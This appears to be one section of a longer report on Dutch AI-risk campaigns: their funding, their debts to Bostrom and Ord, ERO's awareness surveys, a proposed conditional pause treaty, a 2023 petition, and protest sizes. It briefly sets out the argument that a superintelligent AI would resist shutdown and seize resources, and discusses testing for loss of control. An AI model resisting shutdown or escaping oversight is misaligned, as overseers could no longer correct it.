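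Van Heezik was more careful than Sacks. He wrote that the source of the money did not prove a conspiracy, and that the billionaires were competing with each other, including over AI safety. Tallinn and Moskovitz had both invested early in Anthropic, which markets itself as the responsible AI company, so public worry about safety might benefit their investments. Meindertsma told him that the attempt to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive that month also counted against a conspiracy, because it showed worried scientists in conflict with people who wanted to make money. Meindertsma's argument is a fair response to claims of an industry-wide plot, but it does not address the investors' possible financial interest in safety fears.

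That point has some force for ordinary safety research. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth was still heavily exposed to AI. But it would be strange for an investor in Anthropic to want a pause, which would stop the company from developing the models it hopes to sell. Self-interest would better explain why PauseAI got so little from these donors. Even that explanation is doubtful for Tallinn, whose 2025 round recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped.

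Van Heezik's argument is more convincing when he points out that Barten and Meindertsma had learned from Nick Bostrom, whose institute in Oxford had billionaire funding. Rich donors may therefore have influenced the campaigns by funding ideas years before either campaign had a bank account. But they did not fund all of those ideas. By van Heezik's own account, Bostrom published his most famous scenario, about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, in 2003, two years before the institute opened.

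His description also fits PauseAI better now than when he wrote it. By 2026 PauseAI's largest single funder was the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* record $45.2 million in contributions for that year, so it could keep PauseAI going for a long time or drop it with little effect on its own budget. Losing that funding would noticeably affect PauseAI's budget.

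### What donors can change

A funder can influence a campaign that depends on its money, but that dependence does not prove that it has done so. Donors usually look for people who already agree with them. The institute and PauseAI had both been calling for a pause since the spring of 2023, before the 2025 grant, so their agreement is not evidence that the grant changed PauseAI's position.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) process makes it even harder to infer a donor's intentions from a grant. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give, and it started in 2019 with about $2 million that ultimately came from Tallinn. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. An applicant can get money with the support of only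 one group of evaluators. AI Safety Camp received $200,000 entirely on the recommendations of the three evaluators on one of the round's three tracks, while the others recommended nothing. If the 2022 round worked in a similar way, ERO's grant shows that Tallinn was willing to fund it, and perhaps that one or two evaluators favored it.

Better evidence of influence would be a condition in a grant agreement, or a campaign that changed its message to please a donor. One change of wording did have suspicious timing. The newsletter that announced the Future of Life Institute's money also announced that PauseAI had dropped the word "temporary" from its demand for a pause. PauseAI explained that the word had led some people to expect a short pause, and said its position had not changed. There is no sign that the institute asked for the change.

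A list of funders can also be misleading. Google gives PauseAI free advertising worth up to $10,000 a month, as it does for many charities. Over a year, that could be worth more than Colbourn's gift. But it doesn't mean that Google supports the campaign, and PauseAI has protested outside Google DeepMind's London office.

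## Which ideas did campaigners take over, and how did they adapt them?

The Dutch campaigns ERO and PauseAI both took their account of the danger from writers whom effective altruists and rationalists admired, above all Nick Bostrom, but were less interested in those writers' proposed solutions. Bostrom hoped that researchers would learn to make a superhuman AI safe, and many effective altruists tried to help by working quietly with AI companies and officials. ERO and PauseAI want governments to stop anyone from building such a system until it is safe, and they think this will require public pressure.

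### Bostrom's argument without the posthumans

The superintelligent AI in Bostrom's paperclip story would have reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. Bostrom later generalized the story in *Superintelligence*, arguing that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. The argument also requires the system to become too powerful to correct before anyone notices that its goal is wrong. This step is the easiest to doubt, since engineers normally find a product's faults in a weak version first.

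Bostrom was concerned with much more than the survival of people now alive. In a hostile lecture, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary says he introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman (Crary, 2026). She adds that a year later he argued that settling space would be so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be our top moral priority.

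The Dutch campaigners left nearly all of this out. Neither ERO nor PauseAI asks the public to care about other galaxies.

Meindertsma simplified the argument further. He told van Heezik that he preferred to speak of "catastrophic risks", which include disasters short of extinction. The scenario that worried him most involved an AI that was not superintelligent but was better than a good hacker at finding security flaws. Anyone could use it to write a virus that disabled most of the world's devices, on which the food supply depends. This is easier to believe than the paperclip scenario, but it supports a pause less directly, because restricting access to the AI and repairing software faster might stop a hacker, though neither would do much about a machine that resists correction.

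In November 2023 he also thought that an AI that could end humanity might exist within a year. About a year later Barten, his fellow board member at PauseAI, wrote in TIME that all current AI was far below the level at which people could lose control of it.

Barten may have got the argument from Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute, as well as from Bostrom. Someone replying for ERO under the LessWrong copy of *Paper Summary*, a post about ERO's research, wrote that a talk by Sandberg had convinced them a few years earlier. The commenter was probably Barten, who usually posted for ERO. They said the talk had caused them stress at times but had also led to work they found meaningful.

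Barten clearly departs from Bostrom on the remedy. In TIME, he called alignment a problematic solution from the start. He argued that progress on it had been much slower than progress in AI itself, that nobody agreed on which values to give a superhuman AI, and that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop other people's unfriendly ones. Bostrom's answer to the last point was that the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to prevent any rivals.

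### One in six

ERO also quoted Toby Ord's estimate, from *The Precipice* (2020), that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Ord is an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism and worked at Bostrom's institute. He put the chance of such a catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten, more than from all other causes combined.

These numbers are Ord's considered judgement, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His definition of a catastrophe also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose the chance of a good future. His one in six therefore covers more than extinction, though a newspaper reader could easily take it as the probability of extinction alone.

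Surveys of experts don't give a firmer figure. Van Heezik reported that in some surveys AI developers put the chance of extinction from AI at between 10 and 30%. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate for outcomes such as extinction was 5%. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, objected that there was no scientific evidence for such estimates. Meindertsma asked how much that mattered, given how serious the risk was. He thought being able to imagine the scenarios was reason enough for research and precaution.

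That reply is a reasonable argument for research, because research costs little. It is a weaker argument for a pause, which would also delay any benefits of the technology. The case for a pause depends on the size of the probability and the chance that a pause would work.

### Why many effective altruists preferred to work quietly

Effective altruists usually judge a cause by how much an extra person or euro would achieve. When the Existential Risk Observatory announced itself in 2021, it applied this test to activities within a single cause, existential risk. It expected wider awareness to bring more talent, money and research institutes to the field, make the subject a higher priority, and make humanity's response more robust. It planned to show that its method worked in the Netherlands, then copy the method to the countries where it would do the most good.

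Many effective altruists had used the same test and reached the opposite conclusion. They expected a small number of engineers, executives and officials to decide how to build advanced AI, so one researcher in the right laboratory, or one adviser to the right minister, might achieve more than a thousand marchers. A public campaign could make such insiders lose their access, tie the subject to one political party, or make scientists so defensive that they stopped listening. Some also worried that telling the world how powerful AI might become would encourage more governments and companies to race to build it.

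ERO replied that books and articles in The Guardian, The Economist and The New Yorker had already publicised existential risk. It had looked through the reactions on social media and found little panic, depression or politicisation. This check was sensible but could detect only part of the problem, because readers who comment on an article may not be typical, and a subject seldom becomes party-political before politicians have to vote on it.

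On LessWrong, ERO's representative made a moral argument instead. A commenter who was planning a similar project did not want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". The representative answered that people can generally handle such emotions and have a right to know. The representative knew nobody who wished to have been kept ignorant of climate change in the nineties, and said many would have been furious to learn that someone had deliberately kept it from them. The right to know is the campaigners' best answer because it holds whether or not publicity reduces the risk, as long as the warning is roughly true.

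PauseAI wants a treaty that binds everyone, because a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and a country that stops alone may fear something worse. Governments are unlikely to negotiate one unless voters and members of parliament press them, which is the purpose of the protests, letters and lobbying. From this point of view, the quiet approach looks much worse, because safety researchers inside a company can improve its products but cannot make its competitors stop. Ellen had also concluded, before he left effective altruism, that these researchers were helping the companies go faster.

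It is doubtful that public pressure would lead to a treaty. Protests in The Hague or London may influence the Dutch or British government, but an effective pause would also need the United States and China, and it is hard to see how demonstrations would persuade China.

The two campaigns also disagree somewhat about what should come first. Barten doubts that activism can achieve much until the public is informed, though he values PauseAI because its protests help to inform people. After ChatGPT came out, he also wanted more people to work on regulation, writing that a "window of opportunity" was opening but that robust proposals for regulation and international coordination were both lacking.

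### Can awareness be measured?

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) at first measured its success by counting newspaper articles. In December 2022 it began surveying people, and its researcher Alexia Georgiadis tested whether articles and videos about AI and extinction changed their views. Its *Paper Summary* (2023) describes ten surveys with 50 participants each. The 500 participants were American and Dutch adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

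Each participant answered questions, read an article or watched a video, and then answered the questions again. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next hundred years, in order of probability. Georgiadis counted a participant as more aware if AI appeared only on their second list or ranked higher there than on the first. Participants also said how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction within a century.

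On average, 40% of participants became more aware by the first measure, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles, and women and people with a bachelor's degree changed their answers more than others. Participants trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, which suited the organisation because it had already decided to concentrate on newspapers. Greater awareness did not increase participants' support for military involvement in AI.

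The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether participants were persuaded or only reminded of AI. People who have just read about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked to name three causes of extinction. Even so, 60% did not move it up their list. Georgiadis also didn't test how long the effect lasted. The summary cites earlier research for the claim that about half of such effects tend to persist. A commenter on the EA Forum warned that Prolific's American participants were unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The summary combines the two countries in its main results, so readers can learn little from it about the Dutch.

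The two questions also gave different pictures of what people believed beforehand. More than 90% of respondents did not list AI, robots or anything similar among their three most likely causes of extinction. Yet when asked about AI by name, they gave an average estimate of 13.5%, higher than Ord's one in ten for a broader kind of catastrophe. A few very high answers may have raised the average, but it seems that many people will agree that AI could end humanity when asked, though they otherwise hardly think about it. If so, ERO needed to get the public's attention more than it needed to convince people.

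The Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up study, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. An article from The Economist made 52% of its readers more aware, the highest share, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. ERO suggested that people respond more to sources they trust. An article that Barten had written for TIME with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction by about 4 percentage points, one of the two smallest increases. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in the same magazine raised them by 11.

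ERO has continued to ask Americans for their three likeliest causes of extinction. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (Otto), Barten gives the share who mentioned AI without prompting:

| Survey | Share of Americans who mentioned AI |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Latest, more than five years after ERO began | 24% |

With about 300 people in each survey, the increase from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the increase from 7% to 24% could not. Barten called the method rough, since some participants had not taken the questions seriously, and he did not think the 24% meant much by itself. Awareness has still grown a lot, but ERO can claim very little credit for this, because ChatGPT came out just before the first survey and AI has been in the news ever since.

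It is also uncertain how much awareness changes policy. Barten reported that people who were aware of the risk often supported strong measures, including a government-mandated pause, but he thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely. In an EA Forum post arguing for public outreach, Wilson reported that three minutes of information made 79% of respondents more concerned about catastrophic risks and made 80% of them more supportive of federal regulation. These figures have the same weakness as ERO's, because respondents answered straight after receiving the information.

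A master's dissertation at Oxford tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. According to *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, which reports the results, fear and a credible message made people see a greater risk. Convincing them that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. If that is right, ERO needed to offer a solution as well as a warning.

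### The conditional treaty

Barten had come to a similar view by November 2024. He opened his TIME article by suggesting that people had stayed passive about extinction partly because there seemed to be no solution. An earlier TIME article of his had called a pause "humanity's best bet" in its title. He now wrote that many people found PauseAI's treaty politically unpalatable, since human-level AI might still be a long way off and the technology could do a lot of good in the meantime. But he added that another breakthrough might bring it within months, too quickly to negotiate anything. He proposed a treaty that countries would sign immediately and that would stop AI development only if a danger point came close.

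Barten based his proposed treaty on "if-then commitments", promises to act if a system shows a specified dangerous ability, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in a paper in Science. Signatories would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The United States and China would both have to sign. Public AI safety institutes, which several governments had set up to test advanced models, would set the threshold for a halt.

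Much of AI development would continue during a halt. Systems for a single task, such as finding new medicines, would be exempt. A company could keep developing a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which Barten gave as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century is roughly 0.1% a year, about fifty times as high, though it covers all AI and Barten's limit would apply to each model. No known test could measure such a small risk, so in practice the limit might forbid nearly everything near the danger point.

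The full proposal followed in March 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) uses computing power as a first filter. The treaty would cover any model that needs more than a set amount of computing power for training, whether a company or an army developed it. The safety institutes would set and revise this threshold. They would test each of these models at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings, and private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would report how much their customers used. To catch cheating, governments could track chip sales, look for hidden data centres by satellite and send inspectors.

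The trigger for a pause, which in the 2024 version was loss of control, also became broader. Under the 2025 paper, member states would have to pause a model if the institutes found any unacceptable risk, including malicious use. An AI that could write Meindertsma's virus might therefore trigger a pause.

PauseAI would set its threshold in advance. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that the EU's AI Act uses for models with "systemic risk". Its criteria also include a model's size and whether developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI's computing threshold is more lenient than those in three other proposals the researchers reviewed, one of which would start regulation at a ten-thousandth of that level.

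ERO's treaty depends heavily on the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues openly acknowledge are poor. Small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's result, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A dangerous model might pass the tests, and the treaty would then do nothing to stop it.

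The paper is also unclear about what happens when the institutes are unsure. One recommendation requires a developer to convince them that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next requires a pause if they determine that it does. In many real cases, the institutes would be neither convinced that a model is safe nor certain that it is dangerous. The treaty could be nearly as strict as PauseAI's if developers had to stop in such cases, but it might never stop any development if they could continue. The recommendations also contain no rule for ending a pause.

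Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to evidence of actual harm, so they want companies to report incidents. This is a considerable concession, because their organisation had spent four years trying to persuade people before any disaster had happened.

### The petition of June 2023

Campaigners changed the message of the Dutch petition *Politiek, neem controle over AI* ("Politicians, take control of AI") to appeal to a larger audience. Meindertsma told van Heezik that his first version gave more space to existential risk. He said fewer people would have signed that version, so the emphasis moved to existing problems such as bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Van Heezik wrote that the final text still mentioned existential risk. He called the result a kind of Dutch compromise.

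Almost 600 well-known Dutch people had signed the petition when the organisers presented it to the House of Representatives on 13 June 2023, according to the legal scholar Egbert Dommering (2023). The signatories included the writer Bas Heijne and the columnist Sander Schimmelpenninck.

Accounts name different people as the petition's initiators. Dommering and the trade publication Security Management both name Kees Verhoeven, a former member of parliament for the liberal party D66, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the conservative-liberal VVD. Van Heezik calls Meindertsma one of the initiators. Van Heezik makes mistakes about people elsewhere, but here he was quoting Meindertsma directly. The accounts are compatible, since Verhoeven and Thiessen were the petition's public faces and wrote the accompanying article in the newspaper de Volkskrant, while Meindertsma seems to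 have worked on the underlying text. It is not known how much of his draft survived.

In de Volkskrant, Verhoeven and Thiessen argued that with hindsight, policymakers would have done far more in the early years of the internet to prevent excessive market power, privacy violations, cyber threats and disinformation. They did not want politicians to be passive again. They called for European rules before the end of the year, asked every ministry to work out where AI would have a fundamental influence, and wanted the Netherlands to build up more scientific knowledge of AI. The article had little to do with Bostrom, and readers could agree with all of it without believing that AI might kill anyone.

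Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam organisation for technology and society, still refused to sign. Van Heezik attributed this to an aversion to talk of existential risk among such groups. He may be right, because people in these circles often say that discussing extinction serves the industry. But he did not quote either organisation, and they could have had other reasons, such as objections to the demands or to the other signatories. If his explanation is correct, Meindertsma's compromise persuaded celebrities but not the people who knew most about the harms it now emphasised.

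The government answered within four weeks. In the interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter to parliament, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen acknowledged the petitioners' concerns. She wrote that they had called on politicians to take control and that "we are doing that too", pointing to the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty. She also promised to look into ways to always disclose the use of an algorithm in official decisions, but a motion in parliament and the national human rights institute had called for much the same thing.

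In response to the demand for more research on AI's risks, she wrote that the country was already investing heavily in "AI safety", and gave as her example an €87 million programme on reliable and explainable AI. That work is useful, but it is not what Meindertsma means by the term. Her reply did not mention extinction, which was easy to leave out because the petition gave it so little space.

### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

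Dobbe gave van Heezik the most developed Dutch version of the case against the campaigners. He thought the story about superintelligence distracted from existing risks, and that technology companies could use it to avoid regulation by moving the discussion from current problems to possible future ones. He also argued that seeking safe AI through alignment ignored what safety engineers already knew. They study how people use a machine in a particular setting, and no amount of design makes a hammer safe in itself, let alone an atomic bomb. He called the result "safety washing", a show of concern that gives companies all the room they want.

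His best example was Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted a statement on the risk of extinction in October 2023, promised an institute to study AI's dangers, and said he would not rush to regulate. Van Heezik pointed out that this made Britain attractive to companies that wanted to avoid the EU's rules. A politician can therefore combine fear of extinction with light regulation, but the example doesn't show that Sunak would have regulated more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

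Crary made the argument in Delft in April 2026, at a public event on doing good in an age of big technology companies. She said that longtermism presents building human-level AI as humanity's most important charitable project, which lets AI companies treat bias, exploited workers, energy use and damage to democracy as minor problems. She blamed a moral theory that adds up wellbeing across billions of future lives, because almost any present suffering looks small beside that total. She also doubted that language models would become full agents, able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. This is a higher standard than carrying out long tasks alone, which language models were already doing by then.

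Her argument has some force against a company that builds the technology in the name of future generations. It applies much less to PauseAI, which wants those companies to stop and rarely mentions future generations. She did discuss people who want AI research halted, but she treated their position as an extreme version of the same outlook. Her complaint that people in AI safety leave out present harms fits the Dutch campaigns better. Scholefield and colleagues explicitly leave risks to jobs, the environment and global equality out of their treaty paper, though they acknowledge that these risks matter.

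Meindertsma saw no conflict, telling van Heezik that people who worried about extinction also paid a lot of attention to AI's other dangers. The petition partly supports him, since he helped promote its demands about bias and privacy. But he said it emphasized these issues to attract signatures, so it is better evidence that he was willing to accept the demands than that they were his main concern.

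Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. All the groups then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

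The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect was of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

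This is good evidence against the idea that readers can only worry about one thing at a time. But Dobbe was mainly concerned with what companies and governments do, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Even if voters can worry about both bias and extinction, newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Nobody seems to have measured whether Dutch newspapers or committees gave less attention to present harms because of the campaigners.

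Crary observed in her lecture that since Donald Trump returned to office, AI leaders have moved from warning about the technology to enthusiasm for speeding it up. This shift is some evidence against the theory that companies use extinction warnings to fend off regulation, since they would have had little reason to give up such a useful defence. However, they may have needed less protection from a friendlier government.

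At least one Dutch politician has raised the two concerns together. Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt, discusses both job losses and a ban on AI that is too risky in his policy paper *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*. He also complains that parliament treats AI as just another promising innovation and lacks urgency.

Campaigners may also have a practical reason to talk more about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. They become more concerned when the subject is closer to them, such as losing a job. CFG, the Brussels think tank that published the paper with two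 partners, had supported ERO under an earlier name. Its advice resembles the approach Meindertsma had taken with the petition two years earlier.

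## Was Dutch campaigning unusually visible?

People in the Netherlands founded organisations to campaign on AI risk unusually early. The country's known protests have been small, even for its size. PauseAI counted about 25 people at a protest in Amsterdam in December 2025, and eleven weeks later more than 300 marched in London. The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) got warnings about extinction into large Dutch newspapers before ChatGPT came out, but it did not count articles in other countries, so its figures can't be used to compare Dutch coverage with coverage elsewhere. Dutch public awareness of the issue is even less certain, because ERO has mostly surveyed Americans.

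### Who started first?

Two of the three oldest campaign groups in this list are Dutch:

| Group | Country | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | United States | 2014 |
| ERO | Netherlands | May 2021 |
| PauseAI | Netherlands | spring 2023 |
| Campaign for AI Safety | mainly Australia | by July 2023 |
| Control AI | Britain | by October 2023 |
| No AGI | United States | by February 2024 |
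| Pull the Plug | Britain | by February 2026 |

The last four dates show only that each group was active by then, and the list is certainly incomplete. PauseAI's lead over the Australians may have been only weeks. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from that summer, reported that a petition by Nik Samoylov had reached the Australian parliament on 31 July. A later issue (2023) reported that by October Control AI was campaigning in London on a larger scale than Campaign for AI Safety's own billboard campaign. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported that PauseAI was joined at the protest the following February by No AGI, which opposed human-level AI even if it could be made safe.

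ERO's lead is clearer because it began two years before the groups that formed after ChatGPT's release, though the Future of Life Institute had been publishing open letters on AI since 2015. Per person, the Netherlands, with about 18 million people, would rank far ahead of the United States or Britain, but the numbers are so small that one founder's decision accounts for half of the Dutch result.

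The two Dutch groups were also connected. Otto Barten was one link between them, and Volpicelli reported that Ruben Dieleman, one of the five people at PauseAI's Brussels protest in May 2023, worked for ERO. If ERO made it easier for Joep Meindertsma to start PauseAI, then PauseAI's early start in the Netherlands partly followed from ERO's.

PauseAI was also international almost immediately. It describes the Brussels protest on 23 May as its first public action, but its own list of protests begins with one at Google DeepMind in London on 19 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Perhaps it counts only what Meindertsma organised himself. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, as saying that he and the organiser were the only people at the London protest. PauseAI's list includes protests in Britain, the United States,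 Belgium and Australia before its first in the Netherlands, on 11 August.

Benjamin Schmidt, who leads PauseAI in Germany, followed nearly the same path as Meindertsma about a year later. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that as a computer science student ten or twelve years earlier, he had thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away and that other people would deal with it. He became alarmed around 2024 and gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

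### How many people protested?

The Hague protest of August 2023 was scheduled for one hour on a Friday afternoon. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* reports that the activists gave speeches, handed out flyers and talked to local residents, but it gives no attendance figure. The Hague was also one of seven locations for the international protest that October. PauseAI names six of the thirteen countries involved in the May 2024 protests. The Netherlands is not among those six, though it may have been one of the other seven.

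PauseAI (2025) estimated that about 25 people protested in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. They targeted ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the most advanced AI chips. Campaigners in most countries have no such company to target. PauseAI wanted the government and ASML to limit supply to customers who made a binding commitment to a moratorium on superintelligence, accepted checks by an independent commission, and required the same of their own business customers.

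In principle, this would give the Netherlands more influence over AI than its size suggests. PauseAI pointed out that ASML already withholds machines from China and Russia. However, governments imposed those limits for national security reasons, with US support. The Dutch government would find it much harder to impose a moratorium on chipmakers that supply American companies, and 25 people were very unlikely to pressure it into trying.

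More than 300 protesters marched in London on 28 February 2026, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. PauseAI UK has also described it as the largest focused exclusively on AI's risks, which is true only if those risks include present harms. Pull the Plug, which campaigns on such harms, co-organised the march. PauseAI UK said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 of the protesters came with PauseAI.

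On 21 November 2026 PauseAI UK drew about 1,000 people to a march on Downing Street, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same figure, but the organisers may be the source for both.

Stockholm is a better comparison for the Netherlands, because Sweden has fewer people. Several hundred people joined a PauseAI Sweden march there on 5 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish news reports.

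Other countries had much smaller protests. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) gives the organisers' own count of about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before a government summit on digital policy. In Prague on 31 August, student organisers had hoped for at least 500 people. Sedlák's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon* put the turnout in the low dozens at most and reported that some people left because the speeches were so bad. Only eight people had come to an earlier event.

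Dividing by each country's population gives these rough figures:

| Protest | People | Per million inhabitants | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, December 2025 | about 25 | 1.4 | PauseAI |
| London, February 2026 | over 300 | 4.3 | PauseAI |
| Prague, August 2026 | low dozens at most | perhaps 2–4 | Sedlák |
| Berlin, November 2026 | about 90 | 1.1 | PauseAI Deutschland |
| London, November 2026 | about 1,000 | 14 | CiudadCCS |
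| Stockholm, December 2026 | several hundred | 28, if 300 came | Techkoll |

The fairest comparison is between the turnout in Amsterdam and the February turnout in London, because the events were less than three months apart. London's turnout per head was about three times Amsterdam's, or one and a half times if only PauseAI's half of the London crowd is counted. The second gap is small enough that another 15 people in Amsterdam would have closed it.

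The autumn figures are harder to compare with Amsterdam's because so much had changed in between. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked companies and researchers had warned publicly of extinction. A Dutch protest that autumn might have been much bigger than the one in 2025, or no bigger, since Berlin attracted only 90 people in the same circumstances. The Walsroder Zeitung described a Berlin rally that September as one of the first of its kind in Germany, under a headline about why fear of AI brought so few people onto the streets.

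London's protests overtook the Dutch ones quite late. PauseAI UK has said that until about the middle of 2025 its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, which is fewer per head of population than Amsterdam drew that December. PauseAI was tiny everywhere for its first two years, and a dozen people would have been a respectable turnout for a Dutch protest.

PauseAI has also held its main gatherings outside the Netherlands. It ran its first training conference, PauseCon, in London in June 2025 and the next in Brussels. It planned to end the Brussels conference with a demonstration outside the European Parliament (PauseAI, 2026).

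The Dutch did unusually well at only one form of protest, collecting signatures. Almost 600 well-known people had signed the petition that campaigners took to parliament in June 2023. That August, a British petition for a global moratorium, written by Greg Colbourn, later a major donor to PauseAI, had 40 signatures, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*. But Colbourn's petition was explicitly about extinction, which the Dutch one had played down. The Dutch result may show only that regulating AI was popular and that the organisers knew many celebrities.

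### How much did the newspapers write?

ERO set itself targets for newspaper articles and met the first with its two opinion pieces of 2021, which appeared in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and Het Parool, an Amsterdam daily. Few readers of either paper would have come across the subject on LessWrong.

For 2022, ERO aimed for at least three articles in leading Dutch media and three in leading American media. Before the last quarter of that year, it reported two more opinion pieces in a large Dutch newspaper, one with a co-author from the Future of Life Institute. The pieces called for inexpensive measures, such as more government funding for AI safety research. ERO was then one article short of its Dutch target, with several months left.

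ERO had worked out a media method that it thought others could copy abroad. It formed alliances with academics, hired a freelance publicist with journalism experience, wrote articles with their help, and resubmitted any that a newspaper turned down. It also held a drinks evening where effective altruists could talk to journalists and opinion leaders. The evening is a rare documented case of Dutch effective altruists taking part in campaigners' media work, though it does not show that the effective altruists got anything published.

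After the first two articles, ERO announced that it had proven a small organisation could influence a national debate, but it had only proven that one could get published. The signs of a wider debate in 2022 were more promising. A leading columnist had written about existential risk from AI, and another journalist was planning a long article and wanted to hold a public debate. ERO seems to have been in touch with the second journalist, but both might have taken up the subject without it.

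The Dutch press does not look exceptional on these numbers. In 2021, national newspapers and magazines together printed fewer than one article a month on AI and existential risk, even counting ERO's two. According to ERO, leading British and American publications had covered existential risk before ERO started. Ranking the countries would require a count of articles in similar newspapers over the same period, but ERO's count covers only the Netherlands in 2021.

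PauseAI received far more foreign attention than its size would suggest. Politico sent a reporter to a protest of five people, in a week when the heads of Google and OpenAI were touring European capitals. Four months later, *Safety First* (Meaker, 2023) profiled Meindertsma for the American magazine WIRED, based on a conversation at his home in Utrecht. Early readers abroad therefore learned of the movement through a Dutchman, which may be one reason Dutch campaigning has looked so prominent from outside. In the Netherlands, De Groene Amsterdammer published a long, critical article that November, partly about him and Barten.

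By 2026 British campaigners were getting this kind of attention too. PauseAI UK listed MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered its February march.

### Do Dutch citizens know more about the risk?

ERO's awareness surveys give no separate Dutch trend. A Dutch series starting in 2022 could have shown whether the public in ERO's own country learned of the risk sooner.

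Polls in other countries used different questions. In a 2023 British poll by Control AI and the polling company YouGov, 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* reported that October. In an Australian poll by Roy Morgan, commissioned by the Campaign for AI Safety, 57% said AI created more problems than it solved, and one in five expected a risk of human extinction from AI within two decades.

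Campaigners commissioned or co-produced both polls, and both raised the danger before asking for people's opinions, which tends to produce high numbers. Far fewer people mention AI when they name likely causes of extinction themselves, as ERO found in the United States. Someone may well support a ban on superhuman AI when a pollster suggests it but seldom think about the subject otherwise.

A useful comparison would put ERO's open question to similar samples of Dutch, British and German adults in the same month. Measuring general concern about AI would be a poor substitute, since many people worry about their jobs or privacy without having heard that AI might kill them. The British, Australian and American results give no reason to think the Dutch are more or less aware of that risk than others.

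### Campaigns outside the networks

By late 2026, people with no visible connection to effective altruism or rationalism were also trying to stop or slow parts of AI development in the Netherlands.

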